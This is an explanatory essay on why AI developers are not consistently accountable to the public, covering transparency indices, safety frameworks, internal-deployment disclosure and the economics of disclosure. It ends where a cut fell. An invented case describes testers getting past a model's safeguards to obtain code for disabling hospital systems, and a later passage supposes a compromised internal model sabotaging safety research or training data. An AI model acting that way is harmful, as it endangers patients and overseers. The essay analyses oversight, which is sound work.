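# Why AI companies are not consistently accountable to the public, and what could make them so

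## What does it mean for an AI company to be accountable to the public?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These companies are developers, meaning that they train AI models, while most businesses only use models trained by others. Their products use foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and that customers adapt to many uses, from writing software to answering medical questions. A developer runs most of the tests of what its model can do and how it fails, and it has the most complete record of the results. Everyone else, including people who will be harmed if something goes wrong, learns about those results largely from what the developer releases.

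A company is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on the governance of the European Union. Bovens thought the word "accountability" had become too vague to be useful, so he narrowed it until one could check whether a given official or organisation was accountable. He used the term "forum" for the person or body they must answer to, such as a court, parliament, auditor or regulator.

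Accountability between an actor and a forum has three parts. First, the actor has a duty to give information and reasons to a particular forum. A company that publishes whatever it likes, whenever it likes, to nobody in particular does not meet this condition, however much it publishes. Second, the forum has the power to ask for what the account left out and to approve or condemn the actor's conduct. Third, the actor may face consequences, either formal, such as fines or damages, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose these itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to act.

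Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction is what separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The dispute matters for AI companies because several of them publish long reports and talk readily with their critics. This makes them accountable to those critics under the looser definition, but under the stricter one, the critics, or somebody acting on their findings, must also be able to penalize a company for a bad answer.

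Accountability in this sense concerns what a company has already done. A company that consults the public before a launch may get valuable advice, but nobody has yet judged its conduct. Expecting to be judged later can still lead a company to change its conduct beforehand.

### Transparency and accountability

People often mistake transparency, the availability of information about a company and its systems, for the whole of accountability, when it is only one part. Bovens counts it only as a prerequisite, since information can be public without any particular forum examining it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which rules on disclosing training data fall short. The required information may not serve the rule's purpose, its accuracy may go unchecked, and disclosing it may change nothing. Accuracy is especially hard to check.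 For example, if a developer states that people consented to the use of their data, an outsider cannot verify this by querying the finished model.

The tobacco industry is the standard cautionary example. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was public in the 1950s. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report on how the state should govern advanced AI, recounts that cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty even though their own research confirmed the harm. Cigarette packs began carrying a one-line warning in 1966. Litigation eventually revealed what the companies knew, and in 1998 the four largest settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The report concludes that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and that someone independent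 has to verify an industry's claims about its products.

A company can also be fully accountable to a regulator while the public sees nothing, if the regulator receives a confidential report, questions the company about it and can fine the company. The public then depends on a chain in which the company answers to the regulator, the regulator to elected politicians, and the politicians to voters. Secrecy between the company and the regulator is compatible with accountability if the later links hold.

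### To whom the company answers

A company may disclose information to the public, a regulator, investors or customers, and these audiences need different things. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains that investors need to know about risks to the company's finances to decide where to invest. Governments need to know about the company's effects on society and the economy, and campaigning groups need to know about its effects on people. An investor may have no use for a test score that helps a researcher.

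Customers mostly want to know whether they can trust what the product gives them, and current transparency practices serve them poorly. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Current transparency practices reflected their needs very well according to 53% of the builders, 49% of the policymakers and 28% of the users. Participants came from an online panel and personal contacts, so the percentages are weak evidence about these groups as a whole. But the gap is to be expected when technical people write transparency documents mainly for other technical people.

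The audiences also differ in how much power they have over the company. Customers can stop paying, investors can sell their shares or vote against the directors, and a regulator with the right statutory powers can demand records and levy fines. The public can do none of this directly. Bovens lists five kinds of accountability (political, legal, administrative, professional and social). He doubts social accountability most, in which an organisation answers to citizens and interest groups, because such arrangements often lack any possibility of judgement or sanction and a clearly defined forum.

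This weakness matters most to people who never bought the product, such as a job applicant screened out by an employer's AI system or someone whose savings a criminal steals with a chatbot's help. They have no subscription to cancel or shares to sell. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Bovens's scheme to machine learning, holds that being harmed by blameworthy action almost always makes a person a member of the forum, with standing to demand an explanation.

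That kind of moral standing does not oblige anyone to reply. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) examined 43 cases in which affected people, workers, campaigners or regulators made explicit demands of those responsible for an AI system. The organisations challenged often denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the means of complaint or made small concessions to gain time. Even official bodies sometimes could not enforce their demands. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI did not comply with fines under European privacy law, and it had no establishment or assets in the EU for the authorities to pursue.

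### What developers publish, and who decides what goes in

The best-known document is the system card, also called a model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, OpenAI classes all three models covered as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. That classification comes from a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At least 12 companies had such a framework by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Anthropic also publishes risk reports, every three to six months rather than with each model, in which it assesses whether the benefits of its systems justify the dangers. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's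 RSP v3.0*, welcomed these reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Company executives make the final decision on most of this. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the chief executive and a designated safety officer give final approval to each risk report and decide whether its assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report afterwards, and their approval is required only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives,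 according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers.

These committees are forums of a sort, since they can question the people who build the models. But the managers who want to launch can usually overrule them, and nobody from outside the company takes part. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted by the news site Transformer in *We need to know what's happening with AI*, said the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

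### An invented case: the missing test

Suppose a company called Larkspur is preparing to release a model. Its staff run twelve safety tests. In one, testers get past the model's safeguards and obtain working code for disabling hospital computer systems. The managers think the method is too obscure to matter, and the system card, though every sentence in it is true, describes only the eleven tests the model passed. Four months after the launch, an attacker finds the same method and shuts down a hospital's network.

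A software firm that pays to use the model has the card and its contract. Unless the contract promises more, Larkspur does not have to explain anything further, and its sales staff do not have to answer the firm's questions. The firm could impose a real consequence by taking its money elsewhere, but it has no reason to because it does not know about the twelfth test.

When Larkspur launched the model, it owed no explanation to a patient whose operation the hospital postpones, and the patient could neither question the company nor penalise it. A court might later provide all three parts of accountability by ordering Larkspur to hand over its test records, judging its conduct and awarding damages. But the patient would first have to discover that the attacker used Larkspur's model, and would then need a claim that the law recognises.

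The regulator's position depends on the statute. If the law requires developers to report test results to an agency that can investigate and fine them, the accountability relation is complete. California and the European Union are among the jurisdictions that now require large developers to report on risk in some form. If the duty covers only a summary, or does not apply to Larkspur, the agency sees the same eleven results as everyone else and may not know what to ask, even if it has ample power to punish.

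A pension fund that owns shares in Larkspur seems better placed because it can question the directors, vote against them and sell its shares. If the shares trade publicly in the United States, securities law also prohibits the company from misleading investors about material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important to an investment decision. But if the managers had good reason to expect that the failed test would cost the company nothing, they may not have had to tell the fund about it. The patient's injury matters to the fund, as an investor, mainly when it threatens Larkspur's profits or share price.

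For all four, the first obstacle is that readers can't tell from the document what was left out. What companies do disclose can also be hard to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the danger of people losing control of AI systems are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that independent scientists know far too little to join the argument on equal terms. Employees may be the only people who can see what is missing. Anthropic has committed to sharing its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its staff, partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out too much.

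### What would make accountability consistent

If Larkspur had published all twelve results, the public would have had one candid developer. That would have helped, but the hospital is exposed to every capable model on the market. Consistent accountability has four conditions, each of which can fail separately: it covers all comparable developers, produces comparable information, lasts over time and does not depend on a company's goodwill.

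Four of the nine leading developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 (DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral) had no published safety framework. The documents that developers do publish are too inconsistent for a reader to tell which model is safer. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. The leading companies' documents also differ in focus. xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to misuse, while Meta's for Llama 4 gave prominence to environmental footprint.

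Anthropic's commitments can change over time. The company issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It publishes a log of the changes, and frequent revision is not in itself a fault. But the February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to take alone. Anthropic's board approved that change, and no outside approval was required.

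That leaves the public relying on AI companies' goodwill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve frameworks and found that three of the developers committed to continuing public disclosure of their risk assessments. Transformer reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a system card.

A mechanism may meet some of these conditions and fail others. The Future of Life Institute applies the same 37 indicators to every company it grades, so the results can be compared, but four of the nine companies did not return its questionnaire and it could not compel them to. A statute that binds only the largest firms in one country can compel those firms, but it does not apply the same standard to every company.

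### Legitimate limits on openness

Larkspur should not have printed the method that defeated its safeguards, since attackers read system cards too. It could have said publicly that the model failed a test of that type and given the details to a regulator or an auditor. Security is an accepted reason for withholding information, as are personal privacy and trade secrets. Anthropic lists all three as grounds for redacting its risk reports, along with legal duties of confidentiality.

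Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* for the models that developers use in their own research. Disclosure is sensitive here because details of safeguards could help someone evade them, and figures on computing power could reveal strategy to competitors. They propose that developers give the public high-level or redacted summaries, give regulators and trusted outside examiners fuller reports under confidentiality, and briefly delay the disclosure of some commercially sensitive facts. They concede that this will not protect a company from a regulator who dislikes what the full report contains. It should not provide that protection, because embarrassment is not a legitimate reason for secrecy.

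Somebody still has to decide whether a given redaction is justified. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists, and its policy provides for outside reviewers to read a nearly complete report and say publicly whether the redactions are reasonable. The policy requires this public review only when a model crosses a high threshold for automating AI research and the chief executive, the safety officer, the board or the Trust judges that the redactions prevent readers from assessing the risk. The Trust can also request a public or private review in other cases.

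## How much do AI companies tell the public, and is it improving?

Most AI companies tell the public little about how they build their models or what happens once people use them, and there is no firm sign of improvement. The best evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have issued three times since October 2023. The Index team scores every company in a given edition on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, whereas system cards differ so much that readers can hardly compare them. Companies scored 37 out of 100 on average in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Much of this rise and fall comes from changes the team made between editions to its questions, its way of gathering answers and its list of companies.

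### How the Index works

Each question, which the team calls an indicator, concerns one specific thing that a company might disclose about its flagship model, such as the energy used to train it, the results of risk tests before release, or the company's policy for protecting whistleblowers. A company earns one point for a sufficient disclosure and none for anything less. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators covered the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 30 "model" indicators covered its properties, testing and release, and 36 "downstream" indicators covered its use and effects.

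For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) invited 23 companies to report on their own flagship models, and seven agreed. The team wrote reports for six others it thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two researchers then scored every indicator independently, agreeing on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settling the other 138 by discussion. Before publication, each company saw its scores and could correct mistakes or supply more information, which raised the average score by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into answering.

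Companies earn points for disclosing information, so a developer that published alarming test results would get the same point as one that published reassuring results. The scorers judge whether a statement is specific enough but don't audit whether it is true. A company can earn some points by admitting that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing the terms of use, which all 13 companies do, is worth as much as disclosing the results of risk tests, which four do.

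The table shows how the 13 companies scored in 2025 and in any earlier edition that included them.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
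| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the Index's history. At the other end, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The article that Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published under the same title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is the 2025 edition. The latest scores therefore describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

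### What companies leave out

On average, companies earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, 13.8 of the 30 model points and 17.8 of the 36 downstream points. The downstream score makes them look more open than they are, because many of those points reward usage rules and documentation that customers need anyway. Companies earned only 25% of the downstream points about how much people use the model and for what, and 29% of those about its impact. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's own summary, describes the whole industry as opaque about training data, training compute (the computing power used to make a model), how people use the models, and the effect on society.

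Of these areas, companies disclose the least about training data. They earned 15% of the points for describing the basic properties of their data, such as its size, languages and subject matter, and eight of the 13 earned none. Only IBM described its data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. It was also the only company to name the sources of the data it licenses, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Without this information, writers cannot tell whether a model was trained on their books, and buyers cannot tell how far to trust its test scores. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

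Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, does not solve this problem. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but the weights do not show what data it was trained on. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released open-weight flagship models and averaged about 30 on the Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Mozilla also points to a public consortium in Switzerland that released its model's weights, data and training code, so full release is at least technically possible.

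Nine companies named the provider of their computing power, but only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, said how much they used. They were also the only two to disclose what their models cost. IBM put its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Ten companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training. Meta reported emissions equivalent to 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide for Llama 4, or zero after counting its renewable energy purchases. Developers were most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most compute, which are the ones where disclosure matters most.

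Companies say more about testing, but they disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Twelve of the 13 published capability test results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the tests. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, and four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Eight listed the mitigations, or measures to reduce risk, that they had built into the model, and five explained which risk each one addressed. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their mitigations worked, and no company let outsiders reproduce that evidence. A typical company's documents therefore show that mitigations exist but not how well they work. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities because good results help sell a model, while publishing risks may help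 someone sue.

Companies give various reasons for not disclosing information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic gave the standard answer that the information is proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, saying that details of training data could help attackers poison that data, that compute figures could help rivals reverse-engineer its methods, and that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact. Some of these concerns are plausible, especially the one about compute. But the security case for secrecy is weaker than companies sometimes suggest. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the point, and the Index team believes that doing so reduces security little, if at all.

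### Is the decline real?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, states that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. The fall in the average transparency score from 58 to 40.69 is weak evidence of that decline.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same in 2025. The team wrote 55 from scratch and made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging old ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The team relaxed some other requirements, such as by asking for the five largest data sources rather than all of them, so the changes did not all push scores down.

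The list of companies also changed. Five developers that had averaged about 63 in 2024 left the Index, and the four that joined averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to about 49, a much smaller drop than in the overall average. Among these nine, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. The other four fell by between two and nine points, which stricter questions alone might explain.

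The number of companies submitting reports fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index team also approached more companies in 2025, so the share that agreed fell from 74% to 30%. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a business that serves enterprises, and a third said its team was too busy. Participation matters because a company that fills in its own report can disclose facts that nobody outside could find. The seven that did so scored an average of 54 in 2025, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the index team prepared.

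The companies that did not write their own reports probably do disclose less than those that did, though not by as much as their total scores suggest. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that a company can meet only by making something public, such as a change log or downloadable weights. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5, about a quarter less. The gap in total scores is more than half.

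Some of what the companies had disclosed was also hard to find. The team had an AI agent search the same public sources its researchers had used for the six companies. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. An ordinary customer would have little chance of finding information that specialists overlooked after weeks of work.

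The rise between 2023 and 2024 needs the same caution, because the researchers searched the web themselves in 2023 but asked companies to report in 2024. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies released previously unpublished information relating to 16.6 indicators on average, which added 14.2 points to the average score. The public gained from this because the team published the reports. But the companies had answered a questionnaire rather than changed their habits, and half as many answered the next one. The improvement is fragile because it depends on companies agreeing to report each year.

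The stronger evidence of decline is that companies have stopped disclosing facts they once disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the compute, energy use and carbon emissions of training its flagship model, but in 2025 it reported none of these for the successor. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, then stopped naming one. Meta said how many chips it used to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of computation, not the number of chips. It also published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

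OpenAI's change in what it discloses about policing misuse matters more to the public. In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI said that human reviewers and automated classifiers looked for violations, and that it could warn, suspend or ban users who persisted. In the corresponding passage of the o3 card, it said only that the model could refuse to use its image-generation tool when a request might break the rules. Changes like these do not depend on how strictly anyone scores them. But the Index team selected these examples, so they show that some companies disclosed less about some subjects, not how common this was. Mistral's largest fall also came partly from a change of strategy, since its 2024 flagship model was open-weight and its 2025 flagship was not.

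A separate study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. It searched 186 reports that developers issued with new models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, for evaluations of seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. The study is not wholly independent of the Index, because Kevin Klyman worked on both and the Index was one of several sources for the list of models. But its sample is far larger and its scoring is different, so a change in the Index's questions cannot explain its result.

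Reuel and colleagues also found that outside researchers cover bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers do. Outsiders can test a finished model for bias by using it, but they cannot work out from its answers where the training data came from, what the company paid its data workers or how much electricity the training took. When a developer stops reporting such facts, nobody else can report them authoritatively.

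The evidence suggests that disclosure has declined at some companies and on some topics, but has not collapsed across the industry. Meta, Mistral and OpenAI became less open, IBM and Writer became more open, and developers as a group reported less about some social impacts. The six companies that the Index scored in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

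### Which companies disclose more

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose the most. These four (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68 in 2025. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 23. The gap is largest for upstream information, where the four that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others.

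Wan and colleagues think business customers give AI companies a reason to be open. A bank that builds a model into its own service takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know about the training data and the risk tests before it signs a contract. IBM advertises its Granite models to such customers by contrasting them with models trained on pirated data. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has less use for this information and less power to demand it. Similarly, developers told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that disclosures about social impact got low priority unless they helped to win users or satisfy a legal requirement.

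That explanation is reasonable, but the scores can't prove it. All four business sellers wrote their own reports for the Index, while only three of the other nine companies did, so the comparison partly measures willingness to write a report. Among the seven companies that wrote reports, the gap is still large, at 68 against 36. However, Amazon scored 39, slightly below Google, so the gap comes entirely from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. These three may also have less to lose by explaining how they train their models, since they aren't competing to build the most capable ones.

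The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, scored in the middle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all received between 31 and 46. They did worse than non-members on upstream information and slightly better on downstream information, perhaps because large companies have the staff to write detailed usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned.

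Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little benefit in a very high one. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Membership itself may make no difference, because the members have so much else in common, including their size, wealth and competitors.

Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, scored 11 points higher on average than those that did not. This counts xAI, which signed only part of the code, as a signatory. The difference does not show that the code made companies more open. The EU published it midway through the team's work, and Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped to write the code, believe it had not yet affected the scores. Companies that were already more open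 may have been more willing to sign. Leaving out IBM alone also reduces the difference to about four points.

All these comparisons are limited because they cover only 13 companies, which the researchers chose for their importance rather than at random, and the companies' characteristics overlap. IBM sells to businesses, releases its weights, signed the EU code, has its headquarters in the United States and wrote its own report. Its score of 95 raises the average of every group it belongs to, and the data do not show which of these characteristics matters. A comparison at one point in time also cannot show whether selling to businesses makes a company open or whether open companies find it easier to sell to businesses.

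Wan and colleagues conclude that companies largely chose how much upstream information to disclose, and the range of scores does support this. IBM earned every upstream point while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so industry conditions neither forced companies to disclose this information nor prevented them from doing so. But some companies, such as OpenAI, may have more to lose from publishing their training methods than IBM has from publishing those of a $10 million model.

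### What happens after a model is released

The Index mostly records whether a company has disclosed something about one model. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance on responsible AI, looks more narrowly at how much developers reveal about their models' effects once people are using them. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, it reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about 13 organisations (Partnership on AI, 2026). Smith (2026) lists these organisations in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. The list overlaps heavily with the Index's, but it adds Microsoft, Cohere, Stability AI and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and leaves out xAI, Midjourney, Writer and AI21 Labs.

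The reviewers looked at four practices, which they divided into 19 activities:

- sharing information about usage, such as where people use a model, in which sectors and for what purposes
- publishing research on effects on society, or helping others to do it
- reporting incidents and violations of the company's rules
- sharing feedback from users

They then rated developers' progress between 2025 and 2026, separating the leaders in each practice from everyone else. The leaders made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest of the field made limited progress on reporting incidents and violations. Its progress on usage information is unclear because Partnership on AI calls it "limited" in one part of its summary and "moderate" in another.

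Partnership on AI concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. In the Index, companies earned only a quarter of the points for usage data. Both findings can be true because the Index counts every company equally, while a few leaders can greatly increase what the public knows. Anthropic, for instance, has published an analysis of a million conversations with its Claude models and studies of the economic tasks people use them for. Partnership on AI also rated progress over a year, and a company can make significant progress from a low base.

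The public still cannot tell how often things go wrong. Developers report child sexual abuse material that people generate with their systems or upload to them, but not how common other kinds of misuse are. Some developers voluntarily report security incidents, but broader harms to users and society often go unreported. Developers also make more effort to collect feedback about security flaws than about other safety problems. They have warned of risks to entry-level employees but have not published research on the abuse of workers in their own supply chains. This is similar to the pattern in the Index, where companies describe their safeguards more readily than the results.

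Partnership on AI found that developers report their environmental impacts in different ways, and it called for common standards. This lends some support to Google's complaint that no standard method exists, though IBM and Writer published figures without one.

Partnership on AI also warns that developers increasingly share information in private, as both voluntary commitments and recent laws focus on private disclosure. This may satisfy a regulator, but it does not help a school decide whether to give pupils a chatbot, or a researcher find out how often such chatbots cause harm.

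### Models at work inside the company

The Index and Partnership on AI's report say little about the models that developers use for their own work, sometimes before the public knows they exist. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do sensitive jobs inside a developer, such as doing AI research, producing training data, running safety tests or maintaining core infrastructure. They include models that are also available to the public, because those can do these jobs too. A flawed or compromised model in one of these jobs could distort safety research, insert weaknesses into the company's code or corrupt the data used to train its successor, and customers would have no way to notice.

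They propose questions for developers to answer about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Because answering all of them would be costly, they single out four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
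- What share of the changes to its process for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially useful because its answer is a number that can change. If the share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, readers would learn that people were seeing less of how the company builds its models, even if its written policies stayed the same.

Developers have already released scattered facts of this kind. Anthropic said that its staff reported a fourfold average increase in productivity from a model called Mythos Preview, and that it tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. These examples show that companies can disclose some of this information, but each company chose what to reveal and when, so nobody can compare companies or track the same figure over time.

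Charnock and colleagues recommend a separate report at least every 90 days, and sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. Otherwise, a company might use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it and publishing a system card. The 90-day deadline is the more dependable part of the proposal, because the company would decide for itself whether a change was significant.

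Disclosure also has drawbacks. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might hurry to do the same, although reporting the figures confidentially would avoid this. A duty to publish unflattering findings could also discourage a company from looking for them. Reporting them confidentially would be less embarrassing, but the company would still have some reason not to look.

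Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later count against them. That is too optimistic, since a false statement can count against a company only if someone discovers it is false. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, but not to give an outside evaluator access.

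## Why does the market not reward more openness?

Economic theory suggests that the market should reward openness. Buyers who cannot see the quality of a product will pay only for average quality, so a company with a better product gains by proving it. Once the best companies disclose, the average quality of the rest falls, which gives the next best the same reason to disclose. Eventually buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality, and every company except the worst discloses. Economists call this unraveling. If unraveling happened in AI, a law against lying would be enough, because companies would volunteer everything buyers wanted to know.

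### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose four companies each sell an AI model, and the models are worth $100, $80, $60 and $40 to a buyer. Buyers know these four values but not which company has which model. To them, each model is equally likely to have any of the four values, so they pay the average. Each company can either prove its model's quality at no cost or say nothing.

If none of the four companies discloses its model's quality, each model sells for $70. The company with the best model could get $100 by proving its quality, so it does. The other three models are worth $60 on average, so the company with the $80 model gains by disclosing too. The price of the remaining two then falls to $50, and the company with the $60 model also discloses. Buyers can infer that the last model is worth $40.

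*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the logic with boxes of apples. If a seller promises "at least six" apples, a rational buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Grossman showed that this result holds even for a monopolist whose customers have never bought the product before and never will again, the seller with the most to gain from misleading them.

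*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

By this reasoning, a reader who finds no result for a safety test in a system card should assume that the model did terribly, so the developer should publish the result to avoid that conclusion. Yet no company in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, and this did not keep customers away. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week.

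### What a disclosure cost changes

Unraveling can stop early if disclosure costs money. The table shows the same four models, first when proof is free and then when it costs $15.

| Models still silent | Price of a silent model | Who gains by disclosing for free | Who gains by disclosing at a cost of $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, $80, $60, $40 | $70 | $100 and $80 | $100 |
| $80, $60, $40 | $60 | $80 | $80 |
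| $60, $40 | $50 | $60 | Nobody |
| $40 | $40 | Nobody | Not reached |

The company with the $80 model keeps $65 after paying for the proof, so it does better by staying silent while silent companies get $70, but not once they get only $60. The company with the $60 model would keep only $45 after paying for the proof, so it stays silent and gets $50, as does the company with the $40 model. Buyers cannot tell these two models apart, and whoever gets the worse one overpays by $10.

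A cost does not always have this effect. If buyers had assumed the worst from the start, a silent company would have received only $40, and the company with the $60 model would have disclosed to keep $45. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, also caution that a positive cost does not rule out full disclosure. Where several outcomes are possible, they select the one in which silent companies receive the highest price. In this example that price is $50, which both silent companies prefer.

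To be more open, an AI developer has to pay for tests, take on the legal risk of admitting a problem, and reveal information that rivals could use. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies can have legitimate reasons for keeping training data secret, but add that secrecy can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot tell from the secrecy alone which explanation applies.

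Bertomeu and colleagues build this confusion into their model. Each company knows what disclosure would cost it, but buyers do not, so they cannot tell whether a silent company has a bad product or a valuable secret. When disclosure costs are generally low or companies differ greatly in value, companies disclose less as buyers become more uncertain about those costs. They tested the model on managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings and estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. These estimates show that the problem is real, but they come from forecasts of ordinary financial results and do not measure its size in AI.

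### Claims that buyers cannot verify

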